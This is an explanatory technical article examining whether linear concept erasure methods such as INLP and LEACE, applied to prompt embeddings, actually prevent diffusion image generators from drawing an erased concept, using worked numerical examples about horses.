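# Whether linear concept erasure limits what an image generator can draw

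## How does an image generator use a prompt, and where could a concept be erased?

A text-to-image generator uses neural networks to produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many of the best-known generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a picture remains. Concept erasure means trying to stop a generator from drawing one chosen thing while leaving its other abilities intact. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists the usual targets as copyrighted styles, explicit content and private or sensitive imagery.

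As a harmless example, suppose the owner of an image generator wants it to stop drawing horses. Its users send prompts such as "a horse on a ranch", "a barn on a ranch", "a horse on a street" and "a taxi on a street". The concept label, Z, is 1 for prompts that mention a horse and 0 for the others. Z depends only on the prompt, so "a rodeo" has Z = 0 even though the resulting picture may well include a horse.

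### From the prompt to the picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the design behind Stable Diffusion, the family of generators used in much of the erasure research. Given "a horse on a ranch", the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into a sequence of vectors, one per token, called the prompt embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each vector has 768 numbers. In SDXL, a larger successor presented in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), each has 2,048 because the model joins the outputs of two text encoders end to end. The encoders also mix information between tokens, so the vector for "ranch" can contain information about the "horse" that came before it. Deleting only the vector for "horse" would therefore not reliably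 remove the concept.

The picture side does not work on pixels directly. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent into a picture again. During training the system takes the latent of a captioned picture and adds a known amount of random noise ε. A second network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent z_t, the step number t and the prompt embedding c. Training minimises the average of

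‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. To draw a new picture, the generator begins with a latent of pure noise, runs the denoiser, takes away part of the predicted noise, and repeats. Podell and colleagues show samples made in 50 such steps. The prompt embedding stays the same throughout, and the denoiser uses it afresh at every step.

It does so through layers of cross-attention. At such a layer each patch of the noisy latent supplies a vector called a query (Q), and each token of the prompt supplies two vectors, a key (K) and a value (V). The keys and values are linear functions of the prompt embedding: the layer multiplies the embedding by one learned matrix to get the keys and by another to get the values. The output of the layer is

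softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each patch matches each token. The softmax turns a patch's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the patch then receives the average of the values under those weights. A patch where a horse is taking shape will typically put much of its weight on the token "horse". *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays these weights as maps over the picture, one for each word of the prompt. Although the keys and values are linear in the embedding, the layer as a whole is not, because of the softmax and because its result multiplies the values.

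One more operation strengthens the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed to run the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one (∅), and to combine the two predictions:

guided prediction = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, c) − w · ε_θ(z_t, ∅)

The same network can make both predictions because training randomly replaces some prompts with the empty one. Many later papers write the guided prediction as the empty-prompt prediction plus s times the difference between the two, where s = 1 + w. The SDXL samples mentioned above use a scale of s = 8. If an erasure edit to "a horse on a ranch" leaves a faint trace of the horse, and that trace slightly shifts the denoiser's prompted prediction, guidance at this scale makes the shift eight times as large at each step.

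Guidance can also be interpreted as a classifier steering the process. If the two predictions were exact, their difference would point, up to sign and scale, in the direction that makes the noisy latent more recognisable as a match for the prompt. Ho and Salimans caution that with real networks the difference need not be the gradient of any classifier.

### What a vector can reveal about a prompt

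The erasers INLP and LEACE edit vectors so that linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept. In the horse example, a linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs "horse" if the sum is above a threshold and "no horse" if it is below. Researchers also train such classifiers to find out what a representation contains. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, did this inside the generator FLUX.1-Dev, which often leaves out objects that the prompt names. They took the vectors for an object's word partway through generation and trained linear classifiers on them to predict whether the object would appear in the finished picture. The best classifier was 91.0% accurate.

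A class mean is the average vector of one group: here, the average over all prompts with a horse, or over all prompts without one. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For the i-th number in the vector X and the label Z it has a convenient form, which follows from Z being only 0 or 1:

Cov(X_i, Z) = P(Z = 1) · (E[X_i | Z = 1] − E[X_i])

Here E denotes an average, and the vertical bar restricts it to the prompts with a horse. Say a quarter of the prompts mention a horse, and the first number in the vector averages 3 among those and 1 among the rest. The overall average is 1.5, and the covariance is 0.25 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.375. If an edit makes the averages of the two groups equal, the covariance drops to zero, though individual horse prompts may still differ from individual street prompts in many ways.

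Mutual information measures every kind of dependence, not only linear dependence. It is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. If half of all prompts mention a horse, the uncertainty about Z is one bit. The mutual information between an embedding and Z is then one bit if some procedure, however complicated, can always work out Z from the embedding, and zero if the two are statistically independent.

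By the data-processing inequality, if the picture depends on the prompt only through the embedding, it can carry no more information about Z than the embedding does. If the embedding carries a tenth of a bit about horses, the picture can carry at most a tenth of a bit about them, whatever the denoiser computes and however many steps it takes. The random noise at the start adds no information about Z, because the generator draws it independently of the prompt.

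The condition is easy to overlook, though. In SDXL (Podell et al.), the denoiser receives token vectors through cross-attention and also a single pooled vector that summarises the entire prompt. If an eraser cleaned the token vectors perfectly but left the pooled vector alone, the inequality would not apply, because information about the horse could still reach the denoiser through the pooled vector.

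### Two places for an eraser

An eraser is a function that takes in a representation and returns an edited one. The first place to put it is directly after the text encoder, where it edits the prompt embedding once, before the first denoising step. Every cross-attention layer then uses the same edited embedding at every step and for every part of the picture. Fitting the eraser also takes little compute, because it requires embeddings of many prompts with and without horses but no generated pictures.

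The second place to erase a concept is in the cross-attention activations, the intermediate vectors that these layers compute while a picture forms. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) edits the outputs of the cross-attention layers. It runs the generator on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, averages each layer's outputs over the patches of the picture, and subtracts one average from the other. This estimates the difference between class means, with a separate vector for every layer and every step. When a user later asks for a picture, the method removes each patch activation's component along the matching vector. A follow-up, *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), applies LEACE-type edits at every cross-attention layer of the generators SDXL and SANA, with "horse" among the test concepts.

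*CASteer* includes a mathematical argument for erasing a concept in the second place, the cross-attention outputs. For small changes, these outputs are approximately a linear function of the prompt embedding. Any change to the outputs that comes from editing the embedding can also be made by editing the outputs directly. The reverse is true only if the linear function can reach every possible output, which it typically cannot, because the outputs of all layers and patches together have far more dimensions than the embedding. For instance, an edit to the outputs can weaken the horse in only one corner of the picture. The argument holds only for small changes and compares the best possible edit in each place, so it does not show that a given eraser with a fixed formula works better on outputs than on embeddings.

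Experiments in the same paper do suggest that the exact location of the edit makes a practical difference. They erased the cartoon dog Snoopy and measured how well the pictures still matched his name, using CLIP score, an automatic rating of how well a picture fits a text. The unedited model scored 74.3. Editing the keys and values lowered the score to 62.8, and editing the layer outputs lowered it to 48.7, both at twice the strength that would exactly remove the measured component. Steering a single layer had a negligible effect. Limiting the edits to the last 36 layers of SDXL left the score at 57.2.

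Both placements differ from retraining. In the fine-tuning methods that Kim and Qi survey, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights until, say, its noise prediction for "horse" matches the original model's prediction for "animal". Other methods compute new weights in one step, by solving a least-squares problem for the matrices that produce keys and values, so that "horse" yields roughly the keys and values of "animal". Both kinds of method are meant to substitute one concept for another, not to remove information about Z from a vector, so a theorem about such removal doesn't directly apply to them.

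The two approaches can be hard to tell apart in practice. *MidSteer* points out that an affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can be folded into the weights of the layer before it. If the layer computes h = Wx and the eraser computes Ah + b, a single layer can compute (AW)x + b with no extra computation. This changes the stored weights without any training, and the activations are exactly those the separate eraser would have produced.

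Newer generators complicate the second placement because they have no separate cross-attention layer whose outputs one could edit. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, which *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) lists among the current diffusion transformers, put text tokens and image patches into one sequence and let each attend to the other. The text vectors therefore change as the picture forms, which is why Baek and colleagues could use a word's vectors to predict that its object would be missing from the picture. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that the older methods need a redesign for Z-Image, a model in which text and image share all their layers, and that using fine-tuning recipes unchanged made generation collapse.

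An eraser can still be applied after the text encoder in these models, provided that it covers every encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) hints at what happens otherwise, although its method retrains a text encoder instead of editing vectors. When the retrained encoder replaced one of the two in FLUX, generated nudity fell by nearly half. The unchanged second encoder is a plausible reason why it did not fall further, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

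### From classifiers to pictures

*LEACE* (2023) bases its argument for erasing a concept from a vector on the data-processing inequality. A model can use a concept only if its outputs share information with the concept label Z, and they can share no more than its inputs do. Because mutual information is hard to compute and remove, the paper instead measures how well a chosen family of classifiers can predict Z. If none of them does better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model.

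LEACE's theorem concerns how well a linear classifier can predict Z from a vector. For a single SDXL token vector, such a classifier consists of 2,048 weights and a threshold. SDXL's denoiser has 2.6 billion parameters, is nonlinear from its first attention layer onward, and uses the same embedding at each of about 50 steps. The owner who wants no more horses needs to know that the prompt "a horse on a ranch", once the eraser has edited it, gives a picture with no horse, or that a horse appears with no more than some known probability. Does a limit on what linear classifiers can predict put any limit on what the denoiser can draw?

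## What exactly do INLP and LEACE guarantee?

INLP and LEACE came out of research on language models, where a common aim was to keep a classifier from relying on a person's gender. INLP trains classifiers to find the directions it removes. LEACE computes a single edit from averages and covariances, and it is the only one of the two with an exact guarantee.

### INLP, round by round

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. For horses it would work as follows:

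1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the prompt vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Subtract from every prompt vector x its component along w, which gives x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier now gives every prompt the same score and has become useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, remove its direction as well, and continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

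Each new w is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection that removes at most one dimension per round. In one test on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3% at distinguishing male-associated words from female-associated ones. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, since their method targets only linear classifiers.

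Even against linear classifiers, INLP gives no exact guarantee after a fixed number of rounds. It stops when one classifier, trained in one way on one sample, fails, but a different linear classifier might still succeed. A more basic problem is that removing a classifier's direction usually leaves the class means unequal.

For example, suppose each prompt is represented by two numbers, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s measures how strongly the prompt suggests a horse and n measures how bright the scene is. Brightness is unrelated to horses, and s and n each have mean 0 and variance 1. On average, s is 1 higher in prompts that mention a horse than in prompts that don't. The covariance matrix of (x₁, x₂) is then [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the difference between the class means, δ, is (1, 0).

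The best least-squares classifier uses x₁ − x₂, which equals s, so w = (1, −1). Removing that direction replaces both numbers with their average, n + s/2. The horse signal is weaker but now appears in both numbers, so the class means still differ by (½, ½). A second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), so no classifier can detect the horse, but the brightness is lost too.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong et al., 2026) proved that mixing a concept with an unrelated feature in this way raises the number of rounds from one to two, even though a single one-dimensional edit is enough in both cases. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) had already shown that INLP with linear regression generally doesn't start with the best direction, so it may remove more dimensions than necessary.

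The classifier can also use features other than the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features would allow perfect prediction. It happens whenever the other features help separate the examples closest to the classifier's boundary. If "ranch" does this for horse prompts, w will include some of the ranch direction, and INLP will damage "ranch" along with "horse". With enough rounds, INLP can reduce every vector to zero.

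*LEACE* compares the two methods on erasing a word's part of speech, with 18 categories such as noun and verb, from BERT, a language model whose vectors have 768 numbers. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of the total, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, since 18 class means can differ in at most 17 independent directions. The choice of eraser also changed which layer appeared to matter most for BERT's word predictions, with the most harm at layer 6 under INLP and at layer 11 under LEACE. Because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to tell how much of its effect comes from erasing parts of speech.

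A simpler method than LEACE already avoids most of this damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how to remove a concept with two values by projecting once along the difference between the class means. A concept with three values takes two such projections. In a test with male, female and neutral words, a linear classifier scored 34.1% after the two projections and 34.9% after INLP, compared with 33.3% for chance. INLP generally needs 10 to 15 rounds.

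### Linear guardedness and equal means

A linear predictor gives each vector x a score b + w·x. A loss function L(score, Z) measures how bad that score is for a prompt with label Z. The loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

X linearly guards Z if, for every non-negative convex loss L,

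lowest E[L(b + w·X, Z)] over all w and b = lowest E[L(b, Z)] over all b

The right-hand side is the best average loss that a constant guess can achieve. Linear guardedness therefore means that a linear predictor gains nothing from looking at X. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to equal class means,

E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0]

and to zero covariance between Z and every number in X. The last two conditions are the same by the covariance formula from the previous section, which gives zero exactly when the average for horse prompts equals the overall average.

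To see why equal means are enough, take any w and b. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each group of prompts, it gives

E[L(b + w·X, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + w·E[X | Z = z], z)

If both groups have the same mean μ, the right-hand side is L(b + w·μ, z), the loss from always guessing the score b + w·μ. Averaging over the two groups shows that this constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor. This holds for any w and b, so no linear predictor beats the best constant guess.

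Proving the converse takes only one loss function, such as cross-entropy. If the means differ, Cov(X, Z) is not zero. At the best constant guess, where w = 0, the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to w is −Cov(X, Z). A small step of w in the direction of Cov(X, Z) therefore lowers the loss, so X does not linearly guard Z.

### The smallest edit that equalises the means

An affine edit r(x) = Px + c turns the mean difference δ into Pδ, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pδ = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this, including the one in Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection. Of all the edits that satisfy it, LEACE has the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖².

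The derivation begins by whitening the data. Let μ be the mean of X and Σ its covariance matrix. The whitened vector u = Σ^(−½)(x − μ) has uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. (If some direction never varies, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) The edit should leave the mean unchanged, because shifting it would only make the edit larger. The amount to subtract from x is then Au for some matrix A, and its mean squared length is the sum of the squared entries of A.

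In whitened coordinates the mean difference is v = Σ^(−½)δ. The edit has to subtract all of the original difference, which means that Av = δ. Each row of A must satisfy one equation, aᵢ·v = δᵢ, and the shortest row that does so points along v: aᵢ = δᵢv/(v·v). Putting the rows together gives the LEACE formula for a concept with two values:

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

We can compute the same edit by whitening x − μ, projecting the result onto v, unwhitening it by multiplying by Σ^(½), and subtracting the outcome from x. For a concept with more than two values, a subspace replaces v. The derivation treats each row separately, so the answer stays the same even if changes in some coordinates matter more than changes in others.

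Multiplying the subtracted term by an erasure strength β changes the mean difference from δ to (1 − β)δ. Only β = 1 gives linear guardedness. At β = 2, the difference is as large as it was before the edit but has the opposite sign.

In the example with horses and brightness, Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so δᵀΣ⁻¹ = (1, −1) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 1. LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first number, which changes (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. An orthogonal projection along δ would set the first number to zero, giving a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2.

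| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Remaining mean difference | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | both numbers (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Orthogonal projection along δ | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) | 1 |

INLP and LEACE both measure x₁ − x₂ here but subtract it along different directions. INLP's projection is orthogonal, so it must subtract along (1, −1), the direction it measures. LEACE's projection is oblique because it subtracts along δ. The condition Pδ = 0 requires the edit to collapse δ but doesn't determine where the edited vectors end up, so LEACE can keep the brightness in x₁, which it reconstructs from x₂. The orthogonal projection along δ discards that brightness. It coincides with LEACE only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, for instance when all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

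The edited vector in this example is (n, n), which contains no information about horses because n is independent of the concept. In general, LEACE equalises the group means but may leave other differences between the groups.

An oblique projection can also make vectors longer, as when LEACE sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). In early experiments that edited every layer of a language model, vectors sometimes grew so large that the model stopped producing valid numbers. *LEACE* solves this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would rise. The blend preserves linear guardedness because both projections send δ to zero.

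### Equal means do not rule out an accurate classifier

The abstract of *LEACE* says the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". Later work often uses similar wording. For instance, *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) explains linear guardedness as meaning that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. These descriptions are false if they are read as claims about accuracy.

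Suppose the vector is a single number x. In prompts that mention a horse, x is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In prompts that don't, x is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both averages are zero, so the data are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. Yet the linear classifier "horse if x is greater than 0" is right 90% of the time in both groups, compared with 50% for a constant guess if half of the prompts mention a horse.

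The theorem still holds, because the rule's rare mistakes are on extreme values. A predictor with score w·x has an average cross-entropy of 0.693 at w = 0, where it ignores x. The loss rises to 0.704 at w = 0.1 and to 1.182 at w = 1, because the predictor is confidently wrong about the tenth of prompts with x = ±9. A convex loss penalizes such errors heavily. Accuracy counts every error equally, however extreme the score, so it is non-convex and the theorem doesn't cover it.

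He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee doesn't cover ranking either. In the example, x is higher for a random horse prompt than for a random prompt without a horse 81% of the time, when chance would be 50%. They add that a classifier trained to the minimum of a strictly convex loss, on the same data as the eraser, gives every example the same score. Ordinary training on those data would therefore miss the 90% rule, but a procedure that searches directly for a good threshold could still find it.

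The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "linearly guarded". In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues call a dataset linearly guarded if no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the more common label. The data in the example are linearly guarded in the sense of *LEACE* but not in this earlier sense. Data can also be guarded in the earlier sense but not in that of *LEACE*. Suppose that a tenth of all prompts mention a horse, and that x is 1 for 30% of those prompts and 10% of the rest, and 0 otherwise. Even among prompts with x = 1, only a quarter mention a horse, so always guessing "no horse" is the most accurate rule. But the mean of x is 0.3 for prompts that mention a horse and 0.1 for the rest, and a linear predictor can use this difference to lower its cross-entropy.

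For approximate guardedness, the gap between loss and accuracy can be even wider. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. It has perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy is barely better than a coin toss's. They therefore define guardedness for accuracy separately.

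Perhaps no single projection can give a strong guarantee about accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct sets of points in d dimensions for which, after any one orthogonal projection, some linear classifier still misclassifies only about one in d members of the smaller class and none of the larger class. For a vector with 2,048 numbers, that would be about one error in 2,048. The result also applies to LEACE, because its output and that of the orthogonal projection along δ can each be computed linearly from the other, as with (x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂). Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a projection based on a kind of median, which outliers affect less, and prove that it forces at least about one error in d + 1.

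These are worst cases, and erasure seems to work better on real vectors. When *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression's accuracy at recovering it fell to chance. But this result comes from one dataset, and the theorem alone would have allowed a different result for a classifier chosen differently.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a single vector, but a prompt embedding has one vector per token. Fitting a separate edit for each position makes the class means equal at every position, and therefore also for all the vectors joined end to end. A single edit fitted to the pooled vectors from all positions only makes the pooled class means equal. For example, horse prompts might average one unit higher than other prompts in some direction at the second token and one unit lower at the fifth. These differences cancel in the pooled vectors,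 so the edit does not remove them. A linear predictor that subtracts the fifth token's value in that direction from the second's would still score horse prompts 2 units higher on average.

The guarantee also applies only at the edited layer. Later layers compute nonlinear functions of the edited vector, and the averages of those functions can differ between the groups even when the vector's averages do not.

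The guarantee also depends on which prompts are averaged, because equal means over a whole collection do not imply equal means within each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a dataset of biographies in which gender is linearly guarded overall but recoverable among the nurses. They also warn that INLP relies on training data from the same distribution as the later test data, and the same is true of LEACE. If an owner fits the edit mostly to prompts about ranches, the guarantee does not extend to users who ask mostly about streets.

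Nobody knows the true means and covariances, so the owner has to estimate them from a sample. He et al. note that linear guardedness holds on that sample but may not hold on new data.

Because the class means are exactly equal on the sample, a classifier can score far below chance on held-out examples. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) considers a dataset after a projection has made its two class means identical. When one example is held out and the means are recomputed from the rest, the mean of the example's own class moves slightly away from it, while the other class's mean does not change. A classifier that picks the nearest mean will therefore get the held-out example wrong, unless the example lies exactly on its class mean. Repeating this for every example gives an accuracy of zero.

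INLP had a similar effect in Johansson's experiments, both on real documents and on random numbers unrelated to their labels. The projection encoded the labels in the arrangement of the data, so a clustering method that groups dissimilar examples often recovered them perfectly, especially when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were examples. Johansson adds that the problem goes away when the projection is fitted on separate data. Therefore, only prompts left out of the fitting can show how well the horse eraser works. A score far below chance on the fitting prompts would not be evidence of thorough erasure.

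### A task that suits LEACE

The main fairness test in *LEACE* uses short biographies with labels for gender and profession. BERT turns each biography into one vector, LEACE removes gender from that vector, and a logistic regression predicts the profession. Removing gender lowered the accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The test measures bias by comparing the classifier's true-positive rates for women and men. Among actual nurses, for example, it takes the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier labels as nurses. After the edit, the root mean square of this gap over all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its percentage of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

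Some of the improvement disappeared when the profession classifier was refitted on the edited vectors. Its accuracy was then 78.1%, and the gap rose to 0.158. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that any linear predictor gives men and women the same average score over the whole dataset. *LEACE* calls this property statistical parity, a term that in fairness research usually refers to equal rates of positive decisions. Equal average scores do not ensure equal decision rates, as the 90% rule shows, and they do little to constrain the rates within a single profession.

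Ravfogel and colleagues had run a similar test with INLP. They trained 300 classifiers in turn, each on the biographies from one randomly chosen profession, then refitted the final layer. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. INLP lost more accuracy than LEACE did with refitting but left a smaller gap, perhaps because it worked on one profession at a time. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ a little.

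The biography task nearly meets the theorem's assumptions. Each text has one vector, the edit comes after BERT's last layer, and a linear classifier uses the result directly. An image generator instead passes the edited prompt embedding to a nonlinear denoiser.

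## Why can a denoiser recover a concept that linear predictors cannot?

By the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about horses to an embedding, but a nonlinear step can turn a difference that linear predictors cannot use into one that they can. So even if the embedding is linearly guarded, meaning that linear predictors gain nothing from it, they may still gain something from what the denoiser computes from it.

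### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version of mutual information for predictors of limited power. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each one turns a vector x into a probability for every value of Z, and V must also include the constant guesses, which ignore x. The V-information from X to Z is

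I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here H_V(Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy, in bits, that a constant guess can achieve, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest that any predictor in V can achieve using X. If V contains every predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. By the theorem in the previous section, V-information is zero exactly when the class means are equal if V contains only logistic regressions.

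V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as its plain text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But an ordinary language-processing model can predict almost nothing from the encrypted message and a good deal from the plain text, so decryption raises the V-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a step creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

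The proof of the ordinary inequality shows why it can fail for V-information. If g predicts Z from t(X), for any function t, then g(t(x)) predicts Z from x equally well, so X must be at least as useful as t(X). For V-information, this argument works only if g(t(x)) also belongs to V. It does when V contains the logistic regressions and t is linear, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. The keys and values in a cross-attention layer are linear functions of the prompt embedding, so they inherit its linear guardedness. The argument does not extend past the softmax, which is nonlinear.

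This also explains why the argument in *LEACE* needs a family of classifiers expressive enough relative to the model. For an image generator, the family would have to include every classifier that runs the denoiser and then applies a linear rule to its output, which is a far larger family than logistic regressions on the embedding.

### Two classifiers in a row

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues studied the simplest case of further processing. One linear classifier assigns each erased vector a label for another task, such as a profession, and a second classifier tries to predict Z from that label alone.

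A first classifier with only two labels provably cannot leak the concept if every predictor in the family V is a linear classifier that gives Z = 1 one of two fixed probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a boundary the vector lies. The second classifier receives a single bit, which it can keep, flip or ignore, so the two classifiers together amount to another member of V. If no member of V gains more than ε bits from the erased vector, the pair cannot gain more than ε either.

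This assumption is stronger than what LEACE provides. In the earlier example, x is 1 in 90% of horse prompts and −9 in the rest, with the signs reversed for prompts without a horse. The class means are equal, so logistic regression gains nothing from x. But if half of the prompts mention a horse, a single bit recording whether x is greater than 0 carries 0.53 bits of information about Z, and a second logistic regression can use all of that information. The theorem does not rule this out, because its two-probability classifiers could already use x directly. Even a single threshold applied after LEACE can therefore leak the concept in principle.

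With more than two labels, leakage is possible on a larger scale. Ravfogel and colleagues place four clusters of points in the four quadrants of a plane. The clusters at the upper right and lower left have one value of Z, and the other two clusters have the other value. A softmax classifier with four outputs can then use the weight vectors

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1)

with one vector per quadrant. For a point at (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The softmax gives the correct quadrant a probability of 78% at α = 1 and 99.5% at α = 3. Once the quadrant is known, so is Z, and a second linear classifier only has to add up the probabilities of the two quadrants that share a label.

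The four scores are linear in the vector, so they remain linearly guarded. The leak comes from the softmax, which compares them. Earlier work on INLP had suggested that a linear output layer could not recover an erased concept, but it did not account for the softmax that usually follows. The theorem applies to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions that each contain a single value of Z. For such data, the outputs of some multiclass softmax classifier reveal Z almost completely, no matter how well Z is guarded against logistic regression on the vectors.

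An experiment on real text gave a consistent result. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for the short biographies with RLACE, an eraser that trains a projection against a linear classifier. They then trained the two classifiers jointly to recover gender, and a first classifier with four to eight outputs was enough to recover almost all of it.

### One layer of cross-attention is enough

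The same thing can happen in a cross-attention layer. The following example illustrates this with made-up numbers.

Suppose a token's vector has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. If the prompt mentions a horse, the vector is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with equal probability. If it doesn't, the vector is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), again with equal probability. Both class means are (0, 0), so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. (As in the previous section, this concerns convex losses. A linear rule that answers "horse" only for (1, 1) is right in three of the four cases.)

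Now let one attention head, a single set of queries, keys and values, divide its weight between this token and a null token whose score and value are both zero. The first token has the score k·x₁ and the value x₂. The softmax gives it the weight sigmoid(k·x₁), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so the output is

sigmoid(k·x₁) · x₂

At k = 2, the four cases are as follows.

| Horse in the prompt | (x₁, x₂) | Weight on the token | Output |
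|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Yes | (−1, −1) | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| No | (1, −1) | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The average output is 0.38 with a horse and −0.38 without one. The difference is sigmoid(k) − sigmoid(−k) = tanh(k/2), or 0.76 at k = 2. A logistic regression gains 0.31 bits from the output of one head, compared with none from the embedding.

Cross-attention layers usually have several heads and combine their outputs linearly. Suppose a second head uses the score −k·x₁ and is otherwise the same. Subtracting its output from the first head's gives tanh(k/2)·x₁x₂, which is 0.76 for every horse prompt and −0.76 for every other prompt. A linear classifier can identify Z from this value without error, and the V-information about Z rises from zero to one bit. The ordinary mutual information is one bit throughout, so the data-processing inequality still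 holds.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows a similar picture, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups of two points after LEACE. The attention head computes such a boundary in its normal operation because its output is a product of two functions of the embedding.

How much leaks depends on how much the embeddings vary. If each ±1 in the example becomes ±s, the difference between the average outputs is s·tanh(ks/2), which is about ks²/2 when s is small. At k = 2, the difference is 0.01 for s = 0.1, compared with 0.76 for s = 1. This fits *CASteer*, in which Gaintseva and colleagues argue, for small changes only, that cross-attention outputs are roughly linear in the embedding. As long as that approximation is good, the layer nearly preserves linear guardedness. The argument doesn't cover prompts as different as "a horse on a ranch" and "a taxi on a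 street".

### Many tokens, layers and steps

A real denoiser has more ways to recover a concept than this one layer. First, attention combines tokens, while an eraser may treat each one separately. Suppose the first token's vector is (a, 0) and the second's is (0, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree exactly when the prompt mentions a horse. Neither token alone contains any information about Z, linear or nonlinear. But if the head uses k times the first number as the score and the second number as the value, its output is sigmoid(−ka)·b. The average outputs for prompts with and without a horse again differ by tanh(k/2) in size, even though Z is perfectly erased from each token on its own.

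Text encoders spread concepts over several tokens, including the ones that mark the end of the text. In one test, *TRCE* (2025) used a prompt that asked for a person without clothes but did not contain the word "nudity". With the attention on all the end-of-text tokens set to zero, the generator still drew a person, but a clothed one. These tokens could also carry information about horses that an eraser fitted to the word "horse" leaves unchanged.

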